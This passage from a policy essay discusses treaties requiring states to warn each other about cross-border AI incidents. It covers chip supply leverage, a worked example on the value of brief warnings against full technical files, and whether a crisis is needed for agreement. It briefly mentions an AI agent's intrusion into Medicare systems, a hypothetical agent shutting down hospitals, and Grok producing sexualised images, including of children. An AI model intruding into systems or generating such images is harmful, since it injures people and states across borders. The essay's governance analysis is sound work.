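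Deploying states can offer their markets, purchasing, energy and components, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The components may matter most. According to the UN Panel, a single supplier holds at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in making advanced AI chips. Two of these suppliers are the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan hosts a frontier developer, but in principle both could restrict supply to countries that promise to share warnings.

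Trying would hurt them badly, since their own companies would lose sales and the United States could retaliate. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, in June. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of the partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A government in that position is unlikely to threaten a boycott over incident reports. It could more realistically offer continued cooperation on supply chains in return for prompt notice when an American AI agent enters a partner's systems.

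Restricted access may serve deploying states better than full access if hosts are more likely to grant it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full technical file on a dangerous model is worth 12 units to a ministry and a one-page warning is worth 10, because the ministry has no laboratory to use the rest. If the host would send the full file one time in five but the warning four times in five, asking for the file brings 2.4 units on average and asking for the warning brings 8. A country with a strong institute, such as Singapore, might value the file far more.

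Developing countries that have asked for a say in the rules would have good reason to refuse a treaty that restricted their access to information because of their nationality or wealth. They could more easily accept one that imposed the same security conditions on every recipient and let a state without a secure laboratory choose a trusted institute to read the file for it. It would be safer to keep urgent notices separate from any dispute over benefits, as with the exchange of virus samples for vaccines.

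A treaty limited to notices would also avoid some of the objections Wilkinson and colleagues describe. China would not have to show anyone a model's weights to tell Australia that a Chinese company's agent had entered an Australian system, and the United States could give such notices without limiting what its companies train. American officials would still dislike another global agreement, though they have already accepted the idea of such notices in their channel with China.

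### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding coordination on AI is close to impossible under present conditions. The two leading powers want an advantage over each other, middle powers and developing countries want access to the technology more than they want to regulate it, and international bodies cannot enforce their decisions. They think a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging, if it were a rare, highly visible shock that concentrated harm and held attention, as Chernobyl did before the nuclear conventions. They do not claim that a crisis would be welcome or that it would necessarily produce good rules.

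So far, the events of 2026 mostly fit this view. The Medicare intrusion crossed a border but did little direct harm. The autumn's measures were a promised Australian law, a two-party channel and several voluntary statements, but no government accepted a new binding duty to warn other countries in general. Still, two rivals agreed in principle to warn each other without a disaster prompting them, so a crisis may be necessary for a treaty but not for every useful arrangement.

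The argument is hard to test, because if an incident produces no treaty, the argument's defenders can always reply that it was too small. That reply is harder to make about the sexualised images that Grok produced, because the harm spread across many countries and sexual images of children are illegal everywhere. Just Security calls the episode an easy case in which the global response still failed. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that a "wake-up call" becomes less likely to change anything as policymakers grow used to AI progress. A run of minor intrusions could likewise lead officials to treat each one as routine.

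Waiting for a crisis is also a worse plan for some countries than for others. The UN Panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because its defences are weaker. Chernobyl's fallout reached rich and powerful states, but if an AI agent shut down hospitals only in Kenya, the political pressure in Washington and Beijing might be too weak to produce a treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis, because the responses they studied, including those to the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, worked best where institutions already existed. They recommend drafting treaty texts that states could adopt quickly and giving safety institutes crisis powers with agreed triggers. Chatham House also suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which would not need a treaty.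 The office could start with a list of contact points and a one-page form, and offer both to governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Host states could decline to use them, but a country that discovered an intrusion would at least know whom to contact.
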